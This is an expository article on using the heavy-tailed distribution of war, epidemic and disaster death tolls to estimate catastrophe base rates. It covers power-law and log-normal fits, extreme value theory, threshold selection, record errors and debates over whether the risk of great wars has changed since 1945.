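# Heavy-tailed death tolls of wars, epidemics and disasters as base rates for catastrophe

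## How death tolls become a base rate

Wars, terrorist attacks, epidemics and natural disasters vary enormously in severity, the number of people one event kills, and a handful of very large events usually accounts for most of the recorded deaths. In the Correlates of War data, the most widely used list of wars since 1816, the median interstate war killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16,634,907, roughly 2,100 times as many. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures and counts 38 interstate wars since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths. Together, these later wars killed about 3.5 million people in battle, about a fifth of the Second World War's total. Civil wars are usually smaller but also very unequal in severity. The median since 1946 is 684 battle deaths, compared with more than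 a million in the Chinese civil war.

A base rate is the frequency of some kind of event in a comparable set of past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate before they look at the details of the current case. They can often get it by counting, but counting doesn't work for catastrophes larger than any on record. No interstate war has killed 50 million soldiers, so the observed frequency of such wars is zero. Two centuries of data would probably show zero whether the true rate were one in a thousand years or one in a million.

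Researchers fit a curve to past events and extend it beyond the largest one. The practice goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and meteorologist who collected data on wars in the first half of the twentieth century and found that their frequency falls as a power of their severity. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that, if he was right, a single mathematical function describes both common small wars and rare catastrophic ones. Data on dozens of medium-sized wars then help estimate how often a war larger than any on record would occur. But if a different mechanism takes over above a certain size, data on smaller wars don't help with that estimate, and they may not reveal the change.

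### Heavy tails, power laws and log-normals

The tail of a distribution covers its largest values. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, even one that falls very slowly. *Economic Networks* (2022) defines this formally as E[exp(tX)] being infinite for every t > 0, where X is the severity of an event and E is the expected value.

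Under an exponential distribution with a median of 7,900 deaths, the chance that a war reaches a given toll halves with every additional 7,900 deaths, and the chance that it reaches the toll of the Second World War is less than 1 in 10^600. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses human height to illustrate a heavy tail. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the present average of 1.7 metres, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

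A power law, or Pareto tail, is the heavy-tailed distribution that researchers fit most often to death tolls. Among events above a threshold u, the probability that one has a severity of at least x is

P(X ≥ x) = (x/u)^(−a), for x ≥ u.

The tail exponent a sets how fast the probability falls, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The model has a threshold u because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, as Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) observe in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Choosing u and a from data is a separate problem.

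In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. With m and s for the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

P(X ≥ x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − m)/s).

Suppose death tolls follow a lognormal distribution in which one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten. The chance of exceeding the median tenfold is then 16%, a hundredfold 2.3%, a thousandfold 0.13% and ten-thousandfold 0.003%. Each further factor of ten divides the chance by a larger number (7, then 17, then 43), whereas a power law divides it by the same number every time. The two curves can lie close together over a limited range, but they separate at the larger death tolls that matter for forecasting catastrophe.

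A wide spread of sizes is not enough to identify the distribution. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of North American bird species, whose abundances span more than five orders of magnitude and probably follow a log-normal. Corral and González's *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) applied one statistical procedure to several natural hazards and found that Californian earthquakes followed a power law, while a log-normal with cut-offs described wildfires better.

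Any forecast from these curves also needs an assumption about whether the process changes over time. In a stationary process, the rate of events r(t) and the distribution of their severity P_t are the same at every date t, so r(t) = r and P_t(X ≥ x) = P(X ≥ x). Decades can still differ greatly. With a heavy tail, a stationary process will produce long quiet runs and then an event far larger than any before it, and an observer can easily mistake the quiet run for a trend.

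### One exponent, several symbols

Papers on power laws write the same exponent in different ways, and the most common source of confusion is a difference of one. Many authors, including Newman and Clauset, state the exponent of the probability density and call it α. The density describes how likely a severity close to x is. It is the negative of the slope of the exceedance curve, and the slope of x^(−a) is proportional to x^(−a−1), so α = a + 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, uses the tail index ξ instead. Its standard tail model falls as x^(−1/ξ) for large x, so ξ = 1/a.

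| Symbol | What it describes | Conversion | Clauset's estimate for interstate wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | chance of a severity of at least x | – | 0.53 |
| α (sometimes β) | probability density at x | a = α − 1 | 1.53 |
| ξ | tail index in extreme value theory | a = 1/ξ | 1.89 |

A reader who mistook 1.53 for the value of a would underestimate the probability of a war on the scale of the Second World War by a factor of about 2,400. Notation can also cause confusion because Corral and González write β for the density exponent and a for the threshold. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) writes μ for what is a in the table, and uses "heavy tail" only for values of μ below 2, which excludes log-normals.

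### From a rate and a tail to a probability

The usual forecast has two parts, a rate at which events arrive and a distribution of their severity. Suppose events arrive at a constant average rate of r per year, independently of one another. Over T years the expected number is r·T. A share p of them exceeds the threshold u, and of those a share (x/u)^(−a) reaches severity x. The expected number of events of at least that size is therefore r·T·p·(x/u)^(−a). When events arrive independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the chance of seeing none is exp(−expected number), which leaves

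P(at least one event of severity x or more in T years) = 1 − exp(−r·T·p·(x/u)^(−a)).

This is the exceedance probability. Geoscientists assess long-term hazards from the same two ingredients, a fitted size distribution and a rate of occurrence.

Clauset's fit for interstate wars illustrates the arithmetic. His data contain 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, one every 1.91 years on average, so r is about 0.52. Of these, 51 killed at least 7,061 people in battle, which gives u = 7,061 and p ≈ 0.54. The expected number of wars that large is therefore about 28 per century. The toll of the Second World War is 2,356 times u, and the fraction of those wars expected to be at least as deadly is 2,356^(−0.53), or about 0.016. That gives an expected 0.46 such wars per century and a 37% chance of at least one. Clauset reports a higher chance, 43%, probably because he averages over many models fitted to resampled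 data, while this calculation uses a single best exponent.

The same inputs give a 27% chance per century of a war twice as deadly, which would be larger than any on record, and a 13% chance of one ten times as deadly, with 166 million battle deaths. The 13% is an extrapolation rather than a finding, because the formula assigns some probability to wars of any size, even those with more deaths than there are people alive, unless the modeller adds an upper limit.

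The formula also assumes that wars start at a constant rate. Clauset finds the gaps between the starts of wars compatible with this assumption, but *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, which covers interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014, finds that the gaps follow a power law. That would mean more clustering and longer lulls than a constant rate produces. For the same expected number of wars, clustering leaves more periods with none, so the formula would tend to overstate the chance of at least one war in a given period.

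### What the exponent controls

If x doubles, the probability that a given event kills at least x people falls by a factor of 2^a. The probability that at least one event in a period does so falls by approximately the same factor, as long as that probability is small.

| a | Doubling x divides the probability by | Tenfold x divides it by | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | infinite | infinite |
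| 1 | 2 | 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 | 3u | infinite |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 2u | infinite |
| 2.5 | 5.7 | 316 | 1.7u | finite |

The mean death toll is finite only when a is greater than 1. At a = 1, events that kill between 2 and 4 million people are half as common as events that kill between 1 and 2 million and about twice as deadly, so both groups add the same amount to the mean. Every later doubling adds that amount again, which makes the mean infinite. Below a = 1, each larger group adds more than the one before it. When a is greater than 1, the contributions shrink and the mean is u·a/(a − 1), which grows very large as a approaches 1 (at a = 1.1 it is 11u).

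Any real sample has a finite average, even when the distribution's mean is infinite. Newman explains that the averages of repeated samples then vary without limit, because occasionally one enormous event outweighs all the others. When a is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the usual error bars around a sample average don't apply. A log-normal always has a finite mean and variance, so the choice between the two curves matters a great deal for expected losses.

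### What the records count

The severity X is a number of deaths, but the main records differ in which deaths they count. Correlates of War counts only armed personnel. According to Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, the total includes soldiers killed in combat and those who later died of wounds or of diseases caught in the war theatre. A conflict qualifies as a war when it causes 1,000 such deaths within twelve months. The project's civil-war totals also included civilians until a 1997 revision removed them. Where historians give only total casualties, the coders assume three wounded for every soldier killed.

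The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) has a much lower threshold of 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, with a government on at least one side. Its count includes civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment, but excludes deaths from disease, starvation and attacks aimed only at civilians (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook*). The series runs from 1989 to 2025 and has low, best and high estimates for each year. The true tolls are probably higher. *The underreported death toll of wars* combines a survey of UCDP's coders with a statistical model and describes a built-in tendency to underestimate. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) has a closely related series for soldiers and civilians killed in combat from 1946 to 2008, and does not plan to extend it.

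A soldier who dies of typhus in camp counts toward the Correlates of War figure but not UCDP's. A civilian killed by a shell counts only toward UCDP's, and a civilian who starves in a siege counts toward neither.

Terrorism databases, such as the Global Terrorism Database, count the deaths in each attack. Disaster databases, such as EM-DAT, record the dead and missing from each earthquake, flood or industrial accident. Lists of historical epidemics give the total deaths from one disease over an outbreak that may last years, usually based on rough estimates by chroniclers and later historians.

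The exponent also depends on what counts as an event. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* looks at single violent events inside wars and terrorist campaigns and finds values of a near 1.5, which implies a finite mean. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports mostly 1.5 to 2.5, again for events within conflicts. Clauset's 0.53 is for whole wars. These results are compatible, since a war's death toll is the sum of the deaths in many attacks and battles, and some wars contain far more of these than others. But an exponent for attacks can't be combined with a rate for wars to estimate how often wars reach a given death toll.

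Some researchers divide deaths by population, which can change which wars rank as the worst. Newman's figures for 1816 to 1980 give battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries at war. By that measure, the worst was the 1932–1935 war between Paraguay and Bolivia, at 382.4, far ahead of the First World War at 141.5 and the Second at 106.3. Absolute counts are suited to estimating how many people a future catastrophe might kill, and per-capita rates to estimating the danger to one person or country. Clauset notes that dividing by world population also assumes that violence grows in proportion to population. Because world population has risen so steeply over two centuries, dividing by it makes war appear to decline in nearly every case, even if the absolute number and size of wars never changed.

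## Estimating a tail from few and unreliable records

The 37% chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War depends on a tail exponent of 0.53, which Clauset estimated from 51 wars. A forecaster who uses this number needs some idea of how far off the exponent could be. They also need a reason to think the curve continues beyond the data, and extreme value theory gives part of one.

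### Two limit theorems

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which dates from 1928 and 1943, concerns block maxima. Divide a long record into blocks of equal length, say 20 years, and keep only the deadliest event M in each. Suppose that the events are independent and come from one distribution. M grows as the blocks get longer, so the theorem uses a rescaled maximum, (M − b)/c, where b and c depend on the block length. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum settles on any non-trivial shape at all, that shape is

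P((M − b)/c ≤ z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)).

The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages. Only the tail index ξ depends on the original distribution. Power laws have a positive ξ. Exponential, normal and log-normal distributions have ξ = 0, where the formula becomes exp(−e^(−z)). If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper limit.

Block maxima waste data. Two centuries of wars give only ten 20-year maxima, and if two great wars fall in one block, the smaller drops out. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, uses every event above a high threshold u instead. For the same broad class of distributions, as u rises, the amount y by which an event exceeds it approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

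P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y ≥ 0.

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ is the same number as in the first theorem. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with a = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no event can exceed u − σ/ξ.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to armed conflicts since AD 1. Of their 565 conflicts, 331 killed more than 25,000 people. For these they estimate a shape parameter ξ of 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12, and a scale parameter σ of about 90,600, which implies a tail exponent a = 1/ξ of 0.67. On this fit, about 15% of the 331 should have killed at least a million people. A pure power law with the same exponent, starting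 at 25,000, gives 8.5%. The two distributions match only when σ = ξu, where u is the 25,000 threshold, so the probability depends on σ as well as the exponent.

Both theorems describe limits, and real thresholds may be far from the limit. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives a formula for the shape ξ that fits best at a finite threshold. For a log-normal in which one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the limiting ξ is 0, but the formula gives a best-fitting ξ of 1.17 at ten times the median, 0.81 at a hundred times and 0.62 at a thousand times. A researcher who set the threshold at ten times the median would probably report an infinite mean for a distribution whose mean is finite.

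Death tolls also cannot exceed the world population, so strictly speaking their ξ must be negative. Cirillo and Taleb argue that a limit so far above the data hardly affects the fit, and they transform the data to account for it.

### Estimating the exponent

If severities above u follow a power law, then ln(X/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. Inverting the average logarithm of n events therefore gives an estimate of a:

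â = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

This is the Hill estimator, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of a that makes the observed data most probable. Its standard error is about a/√n. For Clauset's 51 wars the average logarithm is 1.89, which corresponds to a geometric mean of about 46,600 battle deaths. The Second World War contributes about 8% of the sum of the logarithms, so it has much less influence on the exponent than on the average death toll. Taleb likewise says in *Doing Statistics Under Fat Tails* that sample averages fail for such data but maximum likelihood still works for the parameters.

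An older method fits a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial values with a true a of 1.5. Two versions of the method gave estimates of 0.39 and 0.19, while maximum likelihood gave 1.50. The standard errors of the two low estimates were 0.05 and 0.02, far smaller than the actual errors.

The Hill estimator produces an exponent even for data that don't follow a power law. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the formula uses only the sample's geometric mean, so very different samples can give the same exponent.

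Small samples also bias the estimates. Clauset and colleagues recommend at least 50 events as a rule of thumb, and the war data Clauset used only just meet it. The bias can be worse for the generalized Pareto distribution, which has a second parameter to estimate. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, maximum likelihood performed less well once the shape parameter ξ reached 0.5. They note that such heavy tails are rare in applications, but the estimates of ξ for wars are between 1.4 and 1.9.

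### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low includes events that don't follow the power law, which biases the exponent, while one that is too high leaves few events to fit. Clauset and colleagues automate the choice by fitting the exponent a to the events above each candidate threshold u and keeping the u with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D, the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves.

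In tests on artificial data, this method worked well when about 1,000 or more events lay above the true threshold. War records are much smaller. For 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, with severity measured in battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants, the method gave a threshold of 2.1 with an uncertainty of 3.5.

In *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018) studied the easiest case, data that follow a power law exactly over their whole range, where it is best to keep every event. In large samples, the procedure discards more than a quarter of the data about a quarter of the time, and more than half of it 8.4% of the time. With 100 events, the typical error in the estimated exponent is 33% larger than it would be with all the data. The usual 95% confidence interval, which treats the threshold as known in advance, misses the true exponent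 more than 8% of the time.

Many researchers decide by eye how many of the largest events to include. They use a Hill plot, which shows the estimated exponent against the number of events included, and look for a stretch where the estimate stays level. But these curves wander much like a random walk, so a level stretch can arise by chance.

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 methods for choosing the threshold where the tail begins, and find none that is best everywhere. They applied most of them to 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padua to estimate the level that rain should exceed about once a century. Methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution gave between 108 and 125 millimetres. Methods built mostly on the Hill estimator gave between 48 and 348, including 146 from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov procedure. Belzile and Davison doubt that a correct threshold exists, because in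 most data the body of the distribution turns into the tail gradually. Forecasts of very large wars rest on far fewer events and should also be checked at several thresholds.

### Testing the power law against alternatives

Clauset and colleagues test the fit by simulation. They generate artificial datasets that follow the fitted power law above u and resample the real data below it. For each artificial dataset, they choose a new threshold and exponent and compute D, the distance between the data and the fitted curve. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a larger D than the real data. They need around 2,500 simulations to estimate p to two decimal places, and they reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less.

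For the 51 wars, Clauset obtains p = 0.78. This supports a power law less strongly than it appears to, because in the 2007 tests the average p-value stayed above 0.1 for samples of 100 values or fewer, even when they came from a log-normal or an exponential. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) note in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* that the procedure can also reject a power law on data simulated from one, and they propose a simpler way to choose the threshold.

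A likelihood-ratio test compares two curves. The researcher fits both to the events above u, adds up the logarithm of the ratio of their densities at each event, and divides the total by its estimated standard deviation. A positive result favours the power law. For the 115 wars, Clauset and colleagues obtain +3.68 against the exponential, which rules the exponential out. Against the log-normal they obtain −0.74, which favours the log-normal, but the p-value is 0.46, so chance could easily have produced the negative sign.

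The choice between a log-normal and a power law still matters for forecasting. A power law can give the same probability as the earlier log-normal, with its factor of ten per standard deviation, of exceeding ten times the median and of exceeding a hundred times the median. That power law then gives a probability about 15 times higher of exceeding ten thousand times the median.

### Diagnostic plots and the bootstrap

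Researchers often start with a mean-excess plot, which shows, for each threshold v, the average amount by which events above v exceed it. An exponential tail gives a flat line, and a generalized Pareto tail with ξ between 0 and 1 gives a rising straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The plot for Cirillo and Taleb's conflict data rises steeply, which suggests a heavy tail but not specifically a power law, since the plot for a log-normal also rises. When ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite, so the slope can't be used to estimate ξ. The right-hand end of the plot also depends on very few events, and the last point is the difference between the two largest death tolls.

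A maximum-to-sum plot shows the largest value as a share of the running total as events accumulate. If the mean is finite, the share eventually falls to zero. The same holds for the squares and higher powers of the values if their means are finite. Cirillo and Taleb see no convergence and conclude that even the mean looks infinite, although in their caption for the unadjusted death tolls they claim this only for the second to fourth powers. But the share can take very many events to fall, even when the mean is finite. In a sample of 51 from the log-normal above, which has a finite mean, the largest value typically makes up about a third of the total.

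The bootstrap measures uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the recorded events, with replacement, and fitting the tail to each. With a record of 51 wars, about 36% of these samples leave out the Second World War, and none can contain a larger war. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which recorded events are drawn. It can't reveal errors in the record or a change in the tail's shape beyond the largest recorded event.

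### The margin of error for interstate wars

For Clauset's wars, the standard error of a is 0.53/√51, about 0.07. The usual 95% range, two standard errors either way, is 0.39 to 0.67. As in the earlier calculation, the chance that a war above the threshold becomes at least as deadly as the Second World War is 2,356^(−a). The last two columns assume 28 wars above the threshold per century.

| a | Chance that one such war reaches 16.6 million battle deaths | Chance of at least one per century | Chance per century of one with 166 million |
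|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.8% | 74% | 43% |
| 0.53 | 1.6% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.67 | 0.55% | 14% | 3% |

Across this range of exponents, the chance for a single war varies by a factor of about nine. For a war ten times deadlier, the factor is about 17, because the exponent applies over a longer stretch of the tail. Clauset puts a margin of one percentage point on his estimate of 43% per century. That margin is too narrow to include this spread and probably reflects only the number of simulations.

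One of the 51 wars reached this size. Without a fitted curve, the standard 95% range for the underlying frequency is about 0.05% to 10%. Fitting a power law still narrows that range to between 0.55% and 4.8%, but the gain depends entirely on assuming that ordinary and enormous wars lie on one curve. The table also treats the threshold as known, and the results of Drees and colleagues suggest that the true margin is wider.

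### Faults in the records

A longer record has more events, but their death tolls are less reliable. Clauset uses only 1823 to 2003, a period for which he considers the coverage comprehensive and the measurement bias fairly low. Cirillo and Taleb go back two thousand years and have more than six times as many events in the tail, many with tolls that nobody can verify.

Missing events do little to bias the exponent if they are missing at random. If historians had lost half of all conflicts regardless of size, the rest would still follow the same power law, and only the estimated rate r would be too low, by half. The exponent is biased when small conflicts are lost more often than large ones. If the chance that a conflict enters the record doubles with each tenfold rise in its death toll, a true exponent of 0.8 appears as 0.5, a heavier tail. A threshold high enough that historians recorded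 every conflict above it removes this bias.

Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that their data lack the wars of the Americas before European contact and some from antiquity. They argue that historians of Europe, Asia and Africa are unlikely to have missed a conflict with one or two million dead. That is plausible, but their threshold is 25,000 dead, and smaller wars are easier to miss. Of their 565 conflicts, 504 took place after 1500 and 61 in the first fifteen centuries. When they use only the later period, ξ falls from 1.50 to 1.41. One would expect a lighter tail in the later period if mainly the largest early wars were recorded, though the difference is smaller than one standard error.

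The death tolls of many conflicts are disputed. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million deaths, with a middle estimate of 13 million. Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be a tenth of the middle estimate. Historians long inferred the toll from a fall in the tax census, but that fall may have happened because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people.

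An error in a single toll barely changes the exponent, because the estimator uses the logarithms of the tolls. Multiplying the toll of the Second World War by ten would lower Clauset's exponent, a, from 0.53 to 0.52. If every toll were ten times too high and the threshold rose by the same factor, a would not change, but the forecast for any fixed number of deaths would be wrong.

Errors that grow with the size of the conflict are more serious. Suppose chroniclers were right about conflicts with 10,000 deaths but reported ten times too many for those with 10 million, with the factor of exaggeration rising steadily in between. Tolls that really spanned three factors of ten would span four in the record, and a true exponent of 0.8 would appear as 0.6, making the tail look too heavy. Mixed definitions can have the same effect. Some historical tolls include famine while others count only soldiers,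 and the broader counts may belong mostly to the largest events.

Cirillo and Taleb use the term "named" conflicts for the labels that historians attach to long series of wars, such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War of 1337 to 1453. Merging wars in this way produces fewer and larger events, which makes the tail look heavier and lowers the rate. It also makes the past look more violent, because such labels are more common for antiquity and the Middle Ages. Suppose 331 conflicts give a = 0.67 by the Hill formula, and ten of them, with a million deaths each, were each really ten wars of 100,000 deaths. Splitting them would raise a to 0.70. Cirillo and Taleb consider cutting every event at 25 years, but see no good reason to prefer 25 to 17. Cutting too finely causes the opposite problem, because the campaigns of one war aren't independent events.

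Of the faults in the records, rounding is the least worrying for estimating the exponent. Clauset and colleagues find that treating whole numbers as continuous reduces accuracy by only about 1% once the threshold is above roughly 100, and thresholds for wars are in the thousands. However, historical tolls cluster at round figures like 25,000 or 100,000. If 20 of 331 conflicts were exactly at the threshold, counting them would raise a by about 6%. Belzile and Davison also warn that the standard tables for some goodness-of-fit tests assume unrounded data, so rounding may affect the test of a curve more than it affects the fit.

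### Resampling between low and high estimates

Cirillo and Taleb tested in three ways whether such faults matter. First, they randomly removed up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold, repeating this 100,000 times, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the samples. It fell below 1 only when most of the deleted events came from the far tail, such as the world wars. Second, they drew 100,000 bootstrap samples, of which fewer than 0.5% gave a ξ of 1 or less. Third, they drew each death toll at random between its lowest and highest estimate, which changed only the later decimals of ξ. They conclude that the estimates are remarkably robust, and say elsewhere that the results would survive the loss of a third of the data.

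The deletion test removes at most 10% of recorded events and chooses them at random, whereas the events missing from the record are probably smaller, older and concentrated in particular regions.

The estimate of ξ barely changes when tolls are drawn at random from their published ranges, almost entirely because the errors average out. If all 331 conflicts had ranges as wide as An Lushan's and their errors were independent, ξ would typically move by about 0.02, a sixth of its standard error. That would happen whether the historical estimates were good or bad, provided that the true tolls lay between the low and high figures. This condition may not hold for An Lushan, where Cirillo and Taleb allow a toll well below their low figure of 8 million. Independent draws also can't represent a shared error, such as a habit of exaggerating the largest disasters. Cirillo and Taleb say that using all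 the low, all the middle or all the high estimates makes no real difference. This is a better test of shared error, but it too stays within the published ranges.

Exaggeration alone would have to be extreme to overturn the infinite-mean result. To raise a true ξ of 1 to the recorded 1.5, it would have to grow so quickly with the size of the toll that when 73 million deaths were recorded, Cirillo and Taleb's middle figure for the Second World War, the true number was only about 5 million. A log-normal tail is a more realistic alternative, but the three experiments don't test for one because they fit the same generalized Pareto curve to every sample.

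## The view that the risk of great wars has not changed

A curve fitted to past wars can forecast the next century only if the process that produced those wars is still operating. Some researchers argue that it is, and that the long peace, the period since 1945 with few very large wars between states, is a lull of the kind that the same process produces from time to time.

### Richardson's two claims

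Richardson claimed that the severity of wars from 1820 to 1945 follows a power law and that their onsets follow a Poisson process. Together, these claims describe a stationary process, in which the risk of a war of a given size does not change over time. Richardson thought the same patterns covered every "deadly quarrel" from homicides to world wars. Researchers now largely ignore his claims about homicide, and "Richardson's law" usually means the power law for wars between states.

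In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested both claims on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, a record nearly sixty years longer than Richardson's. The power law passes his test for wars above 7,061 battle deaths, but smaller wars deviate from it, so Richardson's law describes only about the deadlier half of the wars.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Under a constant rate, longer gaps between wars should become rarer by the same proportion with each added year. In Clauset's fit, each gap is about 65% as common as the gap one year shorter. The p-value is 0.13, just above his rejection threshold of 0.1, compared with 0.78 for severity. The longest gap in the data is 18 years. On the fitted curve, a record of 95 wars would include a gap that long no more than about 6% of the time, but his test is not very sensitive to a single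 extreme value. The power-law gaps in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* also count against a constant rate, although that study includes military disputes short of war.

Lars-Erik Cederman proposed a mechanism for the power law in *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003). In his computer model, states on a grid fight their neighbours and absorb those they defeat, and a fight between two states can spread to others. The sizes of the simulated wars were close to a power law. Cederman compares these wars to slides on a sandpile, where grains fall one at a time and set off slides of every size. The grain that starts a huge slide is no different from the others. If wars resemble this, a great war needs no special cause, and no one could tell from how it began that it would be great.

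### Braumoeller on how often wars start and how deadly they are

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made the longest case against a decline of war in *Only the Dead* (2019). His main target was Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence of nearly every kind has fallen. In The Page 99 Test (2019), a blog where authors discuss a page of their own books, Braumoeller quotes his admission that a big part of him wanted to show conclusively that conflict was in decline.

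Braumoeller's findings on how often conflicts start don't fit a constant rate. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate of conflict initiation quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. The number of states also grew nearly tenfold over two centuries, so a rising count of conflicts doesn't mean each state became more warlike. Braumoeller attributes much of the variation to international orders, such as the Western liberal order since 1945. In his view, they keep the peace among their members but make war between rival orders more likely. He therefore claims only that the initiation rate shows no long-term decline, which is weaker than Richardson's claim that it is constant.

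His findings on deadliness are closer to Richardson's. He found no significant change in either of the two most common measures, and the slight increase he did find could easily be due to chance. He also fitted power laws to wars before and after the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that their slopes are equal. *Trends in International Warfare*, his research group's project page, concludes that extremely lethal wars are no less likely today than in the 1930s.

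Equal slopes are not enough to show that the risk of great wars has not changed. In a review of the book, the economist Michael Spagat objects that Braumoeller assumes the two distributions do not differ in any other way and ignores recent papers that find a break around 1950. Suppose the exponent stayed at 0.53 after 1945, but the share of wars reaching 7,061 deaths fell from 54% to 27%. A war would then be half as likely to reach any higher death toll, but a comparison of slopes would find no difference. Spagat also rejects Braumoeller's extension of the curve 100 or 1,000 times beyond the data, as far as human extinction. He does accept that initiation rates have not declined steadily since 1816.

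The Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that, under Braumoeller's curve, a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 50% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the 1990 Iraq war. Such a war has a 2% chance of matching the First World War and a 1% chance of exceeding every international war of the past two centuries. If a century has 50 such wars, a 2% chance for each gives a 64% chance of at least one as intense as the First World War.

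Braumoeller estimates about a 13% chance per century of a war that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. Clauset's best fit gives 19% for the same number of deaths. The two estimates are close but not independent, because both extend a power law fitted to Correlates of War data.

Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, agrees that interstate war did not become less frequent during the Cold War. He and his colleagues compiled a separate list of wars with at least 500 battle deaths. It includes several after 1945 that Correlates of War had missed, such as fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and between France and Tunisia in 1961, and adding them weakens the case for a decline.

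But Reiter also points out that no interstate war began between 2003 and 2020, with the arguable exception of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. At one war every 1.91 years, the chance that a 17-year period passes without one is about 1 in 7,000. This is hard to reconcile with Poisson onsets, even allowing for the fact that the period was picked because it was unusually quiet. Either the rate fell or wars cluster in time. Clustering alone would not make the process non-stationary, since the average rate over centuries could still be the same.

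### The simulation test

In his main test, which concerns severity, Clauset counts the large wars that began in each period. He calls a war large if it is in the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average interval in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 1823–2003 | 24 | 7.5 |

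The long peace looks remarkable beside the period of the world wars, but large wars were nearly as rare in the century before 1914.

To see what chance alone would produce, Clauset keeps the real starting dates of the 95 wars and gives each war a death toll drawn at random, with replacement, from the 95 real tolls. He repeats this many times to create artificial histories in which the distribution of severity never changes. In these histories, a spell as violent as 1914–1939 (ten or more large wars within 27 years) appears with probability 0.107, and one as quiet as 1940–2003 (five or fewer in at least 64 years) with probability 0.622. Two other versions of the simulation, which allow more random variation, lead him to the same conclusion.

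The University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes Clauset's remark that the long peace "has simply balanced the books" after the violence before it. This is true of the averages but could mislead, because in a stationary process with independent wars, a violent period doesn't make a quiet one more likely, just as a run of heads doesn't make tails more likely.

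The figure of 0.622 is the chance of a quiet spell somewhere in 181 years. The chance that one particular period is that quiet is much lower. At least 38 of the 95 wars began between 1940 and 2003, and each simulated war has about a one in four chance of being large, so the chance that no more than five of 38 are large is about 6%. The relevant number depends on why scholars single out 1945. If they chose it because the deadliest war on record had just ended, they picked the start of the quiet spell from the data, and 0.622 is the fairer figure. If nuclear weapons and new international institutions gave them an independent reason to expect a change, the 6% figure applies and the long peace is fairly unusual.

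In Nautilus' *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, Clauset says he also directly compared wars before and after 1945 and saw no evidence of a change in their sizes or in the rate at which they start.

### What a failure to reject stationarity means

Failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. Between 1823 and 1939 a large war began every 6.2 years on average. If that rate had then halved, we would expect about five large wars in the next 64 years, and five occurred. So the record is compatible with a constant risk or with one that fell by half. It is much less compatible with a tenfold fall, which would leave only about a 0.4% chance of five or more large wars in those 64 years.

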